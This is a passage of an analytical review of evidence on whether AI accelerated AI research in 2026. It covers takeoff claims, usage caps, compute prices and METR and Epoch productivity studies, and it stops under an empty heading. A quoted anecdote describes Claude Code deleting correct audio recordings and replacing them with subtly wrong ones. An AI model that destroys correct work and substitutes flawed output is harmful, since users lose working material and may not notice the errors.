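OpenAI said researchers had used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes, and engineers had used Codex to adapt the harness and find out why the system was failing to reuse stored results. It also said that when one researcher wanted to know how much more the new model accomplished per turn, the model wrote simple programs to search the logs of test sessions for signs such as complaints and clarifying questions, ran them and wrote a report. According to OpenAI,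 the model also worked with a data scientist to summarise thousands of data points in under three minutes, and many of the company's researchers and engineers considered their jobs fundamentally different from two months earlier.

Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called some headlines' claim that "Codex built itself" an overstatement. Other software companies were already using agents to manage deployments, debug and handle test results.

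That objection is right about autonomy, but AI research may still have sped up. Debugging a training run is part of research, and doing it faster could bring the next model forward. OpenAI did not report how much time it saved or credit the model with any new training method. Its announcement supports the claim that staff finished some tasks faster, but it does not measure any of the later steps between that and a takeoff. The new model's gains were uneven. Scores rose from 64% to 77.3% on a benchmark of command-line work, but only from 56.4% to 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified.

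### The first takeoff claims

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, drew a bolder conclusion from the two February releases. He wrote that substantial upgrades every two months were probably the new normal, and added, "Welcome to recursive self-improvement." In a companion post, he said that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that this was what the start of a slow takeoff would look like. He warned that it could rapidly turn into a fast one.

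Mowshowitz used "recursive self-improvement" to mean people and AI improving AI together, a looser definition than Anthropic's, which requires full autonomy. His evidence was mainly the pace of releases. Opus 4.6 came about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, but a company decides when to release a model and what to call it, so a short gap may bring only a small improvement. Anthropic had already released three models in the two months to November. Opus 4.6 was clearly better than Opus 4.5 at operating a computer and finding known security flaws. It scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a tenth of a point lower than Opus 4.5, but scores on that benchmark were too close to the ceiling to show much either way.

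In *Takeoff*, a newsletter of 16 February, Trey Causey (2026) wrote that "AI takeoff seems to be happening". Causey's reasons were that minor releases now brought larger gains than major ones once had, that nearly every benchmark was moving in the same direction, and that METR's chart of time horizons had become almost vertical over the past year. The chart's shape is weak evidence by itself, because steady doubling also looks nearly vertical at the end on a linear scale. The comparison of minor with major releases would be better evidence of acceleration, but Causey did not quantify it.

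*Are We In A Coding Overhang?* offered a different explanation. An overhang is capability that already exists but that people haven't yet learned to use. On this view, the most advanced programmers were catching up with roughly tenfold improvements that depended only on their own skill. As an example, one commenter said that asking Claude Code to review what it had just written noticeably improved the result. The same commenter thought another bottleneck was that companies had designed their ways of working before agents existed.

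If there was an overhang, productivity could keep rising for months even without better models. The gain would end once people had caught up with what the models could already do, so it would not be a takeoff, though it would look like one for a while. The idea is also hard to refute, because anyone who sees no gain can be told to practise more. METR's test of harnesses is evidence against the claim that elaborate software gets far more out of the models, but people could still gain by learning to delegate better.

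The post also suggested that a feedback loop was tightening, since lab employees were using coding agents to build coding agents. One reader objected that this improves the harness but not the underlying model. In OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent also helped with training, which partly answers the objection. The post was more cautious about timing than its tone suggests. By its calculation, agents would not complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability until April 2029 if horizons doubled every five months.

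### Shumer's essay and the replies

Matt Shumer, the head of an AI start-up, brought the claim to the general public with an essay that drew more than 55 million views on X within about a day. The version published by Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compared the moment to February 2020, just before the Covid-19 pandemic changed everyday life. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," Shumer wrote. He said he would describe an app, leave for four hours and return to find that the AI had written tens of thousands of lines of code, clicked through the app to test it, and fixed the problems it found, with a result that was "usually perfect".

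Shumer expected lawyers, accountants, doctors and others to have the same experience within one to five years, or sooner. Mickmel's *AI is improving itself* quotes his argument for a feedback loop from the longer original. Shumer argued that the laboratories had concentrated on coding first because building AI takes a lot of code, and an AI that writes code can help build a smarter successor.

In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype". He objected that Shumer gave no data showing that agents could write complex apps without errors, left out METR's 2025 trial, and cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they mostly concern coding and require success only half the time. Marcus also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It had once deleted a set of correct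 recordings of English sounds from her app and replaced them with subtly wrong ones.

These are good objections to "usually perfect", but they are weaker against the claim that something had changed. The trial Marcus cited used tools almost a year old, and he conceded that users could leave the newest systems to run on their own more than before. His more lasting worry was that people check an agent's work less carefully as it gets better, so the remaining errors do more damage.

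Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, largely accepted Shumer's claims about coding but doubted that other professions would soon follow. Bad code may fail to compile or pass its tests, so an agent can find many of its own mistakes, and companies can train models on millions of automatically scored attempts. "There are no compilers for law," Kahn wrote, and no tests that immediately show whether a medical treatment plan is sound.

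Kahn supported this with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and an automated grader's verdicts matched theirs 66% of the time. He inferred that automatic checks of professional work might be wrong in a third of cases. That probably overstates the problem, because the graders compare an AI's work with a professional's, and they may disagree because the two are about equally good, not because either is defective.

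Kahn's reasons for expecting slow automation in law and medicine apply less well to AI research, though he does not pursue this point. Much of AI research resembles coding in that a quick test can show whether something worked, such as whether a new training method raises a model's score. His reasons apply better to research decisions that have no quick test, such as which idea should get months of computing power.

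## Early 2026: gains limited by usage caps and the price of computing

An agent uses far more computing power than a chatbot, because its harness sends the model the accumulated text again at every step. Most individual programmers paid a flat monthly subscription that capped how much they could use a model over a period of hours or a week. By early 2026 many of the heaviest users said these caps held back their output more than the models' abilities did. If they were right, anyone with more computing power could already get more out of the same models.

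### The caps

Claude Code has two separate usage limits (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*). One restricts short bursts of heavy use over a five-hour window that opens with the user's first message. The other, a weekly limit in place since 28 August 2025, restricts sustained use and resets at a fixed time every seven days.

The five-hour window limits people who run several agents at once. Suppose it allows five hours of work by one agent. A single agent can then run without a break, but five agents use up the allowance in an hour and do nothing for the next four.

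An agent that reaches a limit stops mid-task, perhaps with half its edits made and the tests failing. The user can wait, switch to a model that is still available, or pay for extra use. Waiting can also waste computing power. Anthropic stores text that a model has processed so that it can be reread cheaply, but the stored text expires after five minutes or an hour. After a longer break, the model has to process it all again. For 200,000 tokens (about 150,000 words), that costs $1.00 instead of $0.04 at the per-token prices for Claude Opus 5.5. Vonk avoided such interruptions by scheduling heavy work just after the weekly reset.

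From 25 to 31 December 2025, Anthropic doubled both limits for individual subscribers, according to its *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025). People who first tried Claude Code over the holiday therefore had twice the usual allowance, and in January some of them felt cheated. In *The Great Claude Token Heist*, an anonymous collection of complaints, LEX8888 alleged a 60% cut in limits. The end of the promotion alone cut them by 50% from their holiday level.

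Users disagreed about whether the limits reflected a real shortage of computing power. The programmer Kent Beck suggested in April that they had more to do with investors' confidence. One reader replied that long agent sessions had suffered more than single answers, which looked like a shortage. Anthropic also varied the limits by time of day, which suggests a shortage too. It lowered them at peak hours, and Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude's usage limits during off-peak hours* (2026) reported that it doubled them outside the busiest part of the working day for two weeks in March. On 6 May Anthropic announced a deal with SpaceX for more computing power, doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and ended the peak-hour reduction. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* describes the earlier caps as rationing to keep the servers from being overwhelmed.

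Many programmers never reached a limit. Another of Beck's readers used GitHub's Copilot all day on a $19-a-month licence, with software choosing among cheaper and more expensive models, and stayed within the allowance. Heavy users of agents made most of the complaints about caps and also wrote many of the winter's enthusiastic accounts.

### What several agents cost

Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5 at about $0.71, assuming the model reads only 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. Agents often use far more. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour.

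As an example of heavier use, suppose an agent takes 50 steps in an hour. At each step it rereads all the earlier text, reads 4,000 new tokens (including its own last reply), and writes 1,000 tokens. By the end it has reread 4.9 million tokens of stored text. The table shows the cost of that hour on two Anthropic models at the company's published rates for June and October 2026.

| Work in one hour | Tokens | Opus 4.8, June | Opus 5.5, October |
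|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading stored text | 4.9 million | $2.45 | $0.98 |
| Reading new text | 200,000 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| Writing | 50,000 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| Total | 5.15 million | $4.95 | $2.98 |

Five such agents running on Opus 5.5 for eight hours a day, 21 days a month, would cost about $2,500 a month. Anthropic's largest individual subscription, Ultra, costs $200 a month. If it covered all that work, the discount would be more than 90%. But Anthropic states the weekly allowance only as ten times that of its cheapest paid plan, so subscribers cannot tell in advance how many agent-hours they are buying. At per-token prices, $200 buys 67 agent-hours, which five agents would use up in less than two working days.

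Flat subscriptions are therefore hard to sustain when customers run agents around the clock. In May 2026 Anthropic put use of outside harnesses, such as OpenClaw, on a separate credit meter. Axios doubted in *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) that "all-you-can-eat" plans would survive.

Even at per-token prices, the five agents together cost only $15 an hour, well below a programmer's wage. A company whose output grew in step with its token use would pay that. The caps therefore explain the limited gains of hobbyists and people paying for themselves better than those of well-funded teams. Companies that pay by the token also face limits on how fast they can send requests, but Anthropic raised those limits considerably in May.

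### The price of computing power

If AI systems become much more useful, the chips that run them should become more valuable, so Todd proposes watching the price of renting chips. In principle, companies should keep renting chips until the last one earns only what it costs to rent. When better software lets each chip do more valuable work, companies want more chips, and the price rises because factories cannot quickly make more.

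Todd estimated in spring 2026 that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each were as useful as a typical US white-collar worker, who earns around $50 an hour, the chip could do $500 worth of work an hour. The rent would stay far below that if extra AI workers quickly became less useful, but Todd guessed that they would not, because all the world's chips could run only about 100 million of them.

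Historically, the price of computing power had fallen by around 30% a year as chips became more efficient, but in the four months before Todd wrote, it rose by 30%. On the old trend it would have fallen by about 11% in that time, so it ended up nearly 50% higher than expected.

A takeoff should push up the rent for computing power, but so would a popular product. Todd noted that the rise might be a blip caused by Claude Code and Cowork, which could do for $0.30 a coding task that would cost $30 in human labour. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by May. Customer demand on that scale could raise rents even if AI had not sped up AI research at all. Delays in building data centres would also raise rents by limiting supply. A sustained fall in rents would be stronger evidence against a takeoff than a rise is for one.

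### Does more spending bring better results?

How much users lose to a cap depends on what they would have gained from the extra tokens. In *Metrics of Agent Ability* (July 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR describes an agent by a curve, s(x), which gives the agent's score on a task after it has spent x. If the curve soon flattens, one score is enough to describe the agent, and users lose nothing to a cap set beyond that point. If the curve keeps rising, a single score is of little use without the amount spent. The note mostly avoids recommending one metric over another, but it suggests that the slope can be useful in this second case, for example as the number of points gained each time spending grows tenfold.

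Recent evidence suggests that models now keep improving their results at larger token budgets. AISI found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On its computer-security tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget grew from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. In related work, AISI dates the change to November 2025. Many earlier models soon plateaued because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, whereas later ones made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. This would explain why usage caps became a common complaint that winter, since users had less to gain from longer agent runs before then.

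Evaluators disagree about whether the remaining plateaus are real. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns, with a plateau for models from every release period. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) points out that limiting an agent's time or number of steps can create an apparent plateau. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker recalls that METR's researchers expected the curves on one set of AI research tasks to flatten, but the curves never quite did. AISI found large gains on tasks where agents could check their own work, such as coding, but on a healthcare benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

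Higher scores can still be a poor return on the money spent. If each doubling of the budget contributes equally to the 25% gain from the tenfold increase, one doubling improves results on the same tasks by only about 7%. A subscriber whose limit doubles would usually do better to give the agents twice as many tasks. Output could then nearly double, if there are enough worthwhile tasks and someone has time to check the results.

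People may well run out of time to check agents' work before they reach their usage limits. Suppose each hour of an agent's work needs 20 minutes of review. One person can then keep up with three agents by doing nothing else, and a fourth would create a backlog. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of agents' test-passing changes suggests that skipping the review is risky. Someone with no time left for review might hit the usage limit every day and still gain little from a higher one.

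*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) gives another reason to expect steeply diminishing returns. Agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than a person or to be unable to do it, so once they have done the tasks they can do, spending more adds little value. A sensible buyer stops when the last dollar spent returns only a dollar of value. At that point, spending divided by value equals the elasticity, which is the percentage gain in value from 1% more spending. With an elasticity of 0.1, a customer who gets $2,000 of value from agents should spend $200. Customers can therefore benefit greatly while spending little on agents, and a cap near the amount they should spend does little harm.

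METR measured the "expenditure horizon" of AI agents doing AI research, which is the budget up to which an agent achieves at least as much as people would with the same money. The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. METR then spent more than $10,000 running agents on the same problem. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the best horizon was only about $3,000.

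These results are compatible with AISI's, because an agent's score can keep rising while a person's rises faster. The agents also worked alone, and METR thinks people working with agents might do much better. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's set-up was wasteful. For this kind of research, cheaper tokens or a higher usage limit would have saved little.

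### Inside the laboratories

Employees of AI companies do not depend on subscriptions, and they can use models before release. In November 2026 Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. Wildeford gave no calculation. The figure is hard to believe for an average employee, since ten thousand Ultra subscriptions would cost $2 million a month, but it is more believable for a company's largest runs.

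Even a much smaller gap could matter. AISI estimates that a model needs billions of tokens to do work that takes a person a week. At the average price in the Opus 5.5 example, a billion tokens cost nearly $600, which is cheap for a week of skilled work but three times the monthly price of Ultra. A laboratory can try many such tasks at once and keep the successes, so it may see abilities that subscribers rarely encounter. The public would then underestimate how useful the models are for research.

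But laboratories are also short of computing power. Chips running agents for researchers cannot simultaneously train the next model, test new ideas or serve paying customers. As chip rents rise, each token used internally costs more in lost revenue, and even laboratories with huge budgets have to decide whether another thousand agents are worth it.

### Caps and prices in autumn 2026

Anthropic loosened its limits over the year, but not steadily. In May it temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limit by 50%, then extended the increase four times, finally to 31 August. When it announced the last extension, it said it hoped to make the increase permanent but warned that capacity might be tight. It settled on a permanent increase of 25% from 14 September, according to *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026).

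On 30 October Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra subscribers but left weekly limits unchanged, as EconoTimes reported in *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). The cheaper plans kept both limits. Competition probably contributed to the change. OpenAI had just doubled the allowances on several Codex plans, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026).

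Anthropic still limited use of its strongest public models, the Fable series. According to its *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra subscribers can put up to half of their weekly allowance toward Fable, which uses up that allowance faster than other models do. Outside promotions, subscribers to the cheapest paid plan pay for all Fable use by the token.

Renting chips cost more than in spring. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the H100's transaction price at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, well above Todd's rough $2. But the median advertised price was $3.53, and the gap between the two is about as large as the rise Todd reported, so comparisons between sources are unreliable. The price trend for newer chips was no clearer. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the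 last week of November the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85.

Meanwhile, tokens became cheaper. The hour of agent work in the table cost 40% less in October than in June, mostly because Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text. IntuitionLabs (2025), in a guide updated in December 2026, lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have learned to run its models more efficiently, or it may have accepted lower profits to avoid losing customers to OpenAI. Only greater efficiency would be software progress, and the published prices aren't enough to tell the two apart.

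## February to May 2026: attempts to measure the speed-up

Between February and May 2026, METR tried to measure how much AI helped, using a second randomised trial, its own staff's agent sessions and a survey. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, later studied the code that engineers merged into one of OpenAI's products. The results ranged from almost no gain to a more than tenfold gain, largely because the methods measured different things.

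### The second trial

In August 2025 METR began repeating its trial of experienced open-source developers with newer tools and more people. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on over 800 tasks in 143 repositories (the stores that hold a project's code). Some of these repositories were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. As before, METR randomly chose which of the submitted tasks the developers could use AI on.

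When the ten returning developers could use AI, their tasks took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. By these estimates, the returning developers worked 1.22 times as fast with AI and the new ones 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

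The first trial had found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the returning developers' results seem to have improved a good deal. But the intervals from the two trials overlap slightly, and METR (2026) called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". It thought developers probably did gain more from AI by early 2026, partly because participants said so in conversation. New developers saved only a little time, less than the returning developers. That is odd if large, familiar codebases explained the slowdown in the first trial, because the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects. The difference could be due to chance or to the way people and tasks entered the trial.

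### Missing developers and withheld tasks

By late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. One compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some refused to join, so the recruitment bias suspected in the first trial probably grew. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

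As an invented example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. With AI, eight take 3.8 hours each and the other two take one hour each. All ten take 40 hours by hand and 32.4 hours with AI, a saving of 19%. If the developer keeps the two one-hour tasks out of the trial, the remaining eight take 32 hours by hand and 30.4 hours with AI, so METR would measure a saving of only 5%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that developers submit.

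Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR forbade AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up mainly on the longest tasks, the ones they finished without AI were unusually quick, which again makes AI look less useful.

Lower pay probably made the problem worse. METR paid developers $150 an hour in the first trial but only $50 in the second, so they had less reason to accept working without AI. METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but pay and expectations changed together, so METR cannot separate their effects using this data.

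Time was also harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, but with an agent it takes 15 minutes of prompting and checking, plus 50 minutes of the agent working alone. Reporting only the 15 minutes gives a time saving of 75%, while reporting all 65 gives a slight slowdown. The right figure depends on what the developer did while the agent worked. One participant in the first trial said that in everyday work they had kept browsing social media after prompts finished running, which used up much of the time AI saved.

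METR judged the timing problem less serious than the missing developers and tasks, and concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the speed-up. It also noted that only a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be missing, which limits the error.

An independent reanalysis of the published data indicates roughly how large the error could be. Across all the developers, AI reduced the time taken by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. In a model that allowed the effect to vary between developers, the largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25%. The reanalysis also included a scenario deliberately favourable to AI, in which half of the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data. The overall reduction in that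 scenario was about 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast.

The missing tasks could be unlike any in the data, though. For example, AI might cut a 20-hour task to two hours, saving 90% of the time. If such tasks made up a fifth of all work, measured by the hours it would take without AI, and AI saved 6% on the rest, developers would be about 1.3 times as fast overall. For AI to double their speed, these tasks would have to make up slightly more than half of the work. That is possible even if developers held back only a minority of tasks, because those tasks may have been long.

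### Time savings in agent transcripts

Another approach is to study the work people already do with agents, so that nobody has to give up AI. Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it with AI.

Deng measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many sessions the person had open.

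Nobody knew how long the same work would have taken by hand, so Deng had language models estimate it. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions in each session but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then assessed which of the user's requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer familiar with the project would have needed to produce those results. Deng instructed it to exclude failed or abandoned work, agent setup, and fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. If someone typed messages in 18 ten-minute windows, or three hours, and GPT-5 estimated that the results would have taken the engineer 12 hours, the time saving was fourfold.

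| Staff member | Time saving | Average number of main agents running | Hours a day using Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 times | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3 times | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1 times | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9 times | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3 times | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2 times | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1 times | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Allowing for day-to-day variation, the savings range from about 1.5 to 13 times. The top of that range comes from staff member A, who often had more than ten terminal windows open. A wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, so that agents could sometimes run alone for one to three hours. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so Deng thinks they may have missed gains from running several agents at once. But the extra tasks people do in parallel may be less important.

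Deng calls the savings a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive each person became, partly because GPT-5's estimates were probably too long. Deng compared them with 34 estimates by METR staff, and GPT-5 ranked the work similarly but usually gave the higher figure. It also tended to count a request as a success if the user left without complaining, and because it judged each session separately, it could not tell when a later session undid the work. The staff were also specialists, who would have done their usual tasks faster than a typical experienced engineer. When Deng asked several of them to estimate their own savings over a few days, every answer was below the calculated figure.

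Counting time in ten-minute windows also introduces error. If someone reads an agent's changes for half an hour without typing, most of that time goes uncounted, which inflates the saving. But a single short message counts as a full ten minutes.

The more basic problem is that people would not have done all this work by hand. In one of A's sessions, the agent compared 23 software tools against a written specification. A typed two messages, and GPT-5 estimated that the work would have taken a person 13 hours, a 196-fold saving. Without an agent, A might have compared three or four tools, or none. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that about three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. Those accounted for 47% of the hours that all eight were estimated to take by hand. If work like that were worthless, a fourfold saving would shrink to about 2.1-fold.

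The bound is soft because Deng looked only at Claude Code. A person who gained even more from chatbots or other agents could have a total gain above the figure in the table, though Deng doubts this was true of the seven staff members.

### Speed gain and value gain

METR's researchers use the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that people take on only because AI has made it easy. But some of the extra work is useful. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of coding agents, a quarter of respondents described tasks they would otherwise have put off or given to someone else. One was a problem that would have taken weeks, "so we would never have picked it up". If an engineer will spend an hour on a problem but not three weeks, the solution is worth at least an hour of work but less than three weeks. Counting three weeks as saved would therefore overstate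 the gain, while leaving the task out would understate it.

A note by METR (2026) illustrates the difference with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour, so the engineer writes four of each in an eight-hour day. Then AI halves the time a pull request takes, while a document still takes an hour. The engineer still spends half the day on each and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

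With AI, the old day's work of four documents and four pull requests would take six hours instead of eight, a speed gain of 1.33. The new day's work of four documents and eight pull requests would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed gain of 1.5. The value gain depends on how useful the four extra pull requests are without more documents. METR supposes, for illustration, that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. That value rises from 4 to about 5.7, a value gain of 1.41.

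The three figures differ more as AI gets faster. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the speed gain is 1.67 on the old work and 3 on the new work, and the value gain is 2.24.

In general, the value gain lies between the speed gain on the old work and the speed gain on the new work. Economists have long known a similar result about the cost of living, where the measured change depends on whether they price the goods people used to buy or the goods people buy now. METR's version assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. The second assumption is doubtful because participants in the first trial badly misjudged AI's effect.

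Asking how long today's work would have taken without AI therefore usually gives the highest of the three figures. Deng's method applies this question to each session, and METR guesses that Anthropic's staff also have it in mind when they answer the company's polls.

The problem also affects estimates for the whole economy. In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used it for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. METR objects that the 80% applies only to the requests people bring to Claude. A translator may use it to finish simple paragraphs five times faster, while the rest of the translator's work takes as long as before. The overall gain could then be small even if the saving on those requests is very large.

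### The survey

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked them one question about speed and three about value. The three value questions were how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of that month's value they would have produced without AI.

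The median speed gain was 3 times, but the median value gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected an even larger difference. If an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI. That is a speed gain of 3.9, even though AI did not help with the other 36 hours and the website may have little value.

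People found these questions hard. METR worded two of the value questions so that their answers should roughly agree, but the answers differed noticeably. The sample is also unlikely to represent technical workers in general, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey.

METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they lowered their answers because they had the first trial in mind. They may also have lowered their answers too far, or their work may benefit less from AI.

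METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One person probably had agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the quantity had grown more than the value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

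The respondents' memories of 2025 are another reason for doubt. They put their median value gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. Participants in METR's first trial, held at about that time, believed AI had sped them up by a similar amount, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed with it. If the survey respondents overstated their gains by the same proportion in both years, their median answer of 2 times for March 2026 would correspond to a real gain of about 1.3 times. This correction is crude, because the trial covered different people doing work that was unusually hard for AI to help with.

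The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and employers receive most of the benefit when an employee gets more done.

### Code merged into Codex

Survey answers and staff transcripts are hard for outsiders to check, but OpenAI develops Codex in a public repository. Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to 7,524 pull requests merged there between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Epoch had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each change without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then divided those hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved edits for that change.

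The table shows how often a contributor's day contained at least 12 or 24 hours of estimated work. Nobody can do 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so days in the last column suggest that AI did much of the work.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
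| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch highlights a rise from 2% to 8% over a year in the share of days with at least 24 hours of work, but the 2% represents only two days, so the later quarters are more informative. The share was flat through the second half of 2025 and then rose fivefold at the start of 2026, just after programmers began to report that the new models had changed their work.

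The level is much less certain than the trend. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, which is enough to move many days across the 24-hour line. A consistent error would affect every quarter, so it could not easily produce the jump in early 2026. But if agents write longer code or more tests than people would, the models may estimate more hours for a change that is no more useful, and this could produce such a jump. A shift in timing could also look like a gain, because when someone plans a change for three days and an agent then writes it in one, Epoch assigns all the hours to that one day.

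Epoch describes its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. The results also do not give an average gain, and 75% of days in the latest quarter still contained less than 12 hours of estimated work. The contributors are also a favourable group because they are expert users of the tool they are building.

### How large the gain was by spring 2026

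Studies of AI and programming are hard to combine because they rarely measure the same thing. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across the research they reviewed. A typical study used about five.

Still, METR's and Epoch's results are compatible. The trial's estimates of 1.04 and 1.22 times are probably too low, and a rough allowance for the missing developers and tasks brings the overall figure to about 1.25. Six of the seven people in Deng's study had savings of 2 to 6 times, but only on work they chose to do with Claude Code, and those figures are probably too high. The survey's value gains of 1.4 to 2 times lie in between. Epoch's study sets no lower limit, but it suggests that the gain grew in early 2026, after most of the trial's data was collected. A value gain of roughly 1.2 to 2 times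 for a typical experienced user in spring 2026 fits all four. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because self-reported gains have tended to be too high when checked. Someone who runs many agents well, like A, may gain more, but the evidence does not support the tenfold gains that some programmers described over the winter.

If researchers at the leading AI companies gained as much as these users, Kwa's rule of thumb implies that AI research sped up by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5, with computing power held fixed. However, few of the people in these studies worked at those companies, whose staff had better access to models and computing power.

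Individual gains can also shrink before they reach the finished product. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton compared companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using engineering records from 718 firms up to March 2026. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks that firms completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks did not seem to get bigger, either. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes, so Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become the bottleneck.

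The method assumes that early and late adopters would have developed alike without agents. It also counts everyone at a firm once the firm has adopted agents, including engineers who barely use them, so it probably understates the gain for regular users. Counting those engineers would not explain why the extra code led to so little extra finished work.

In the user study *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who worked with coding agents at first wrote more accurate code than people who wrote their own, but understood it less well. When they then had to extend the code without an agent, they did no better than the other group. A trial that stops measuring when the first task is finished would miss this later drawback.

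### Later experiments

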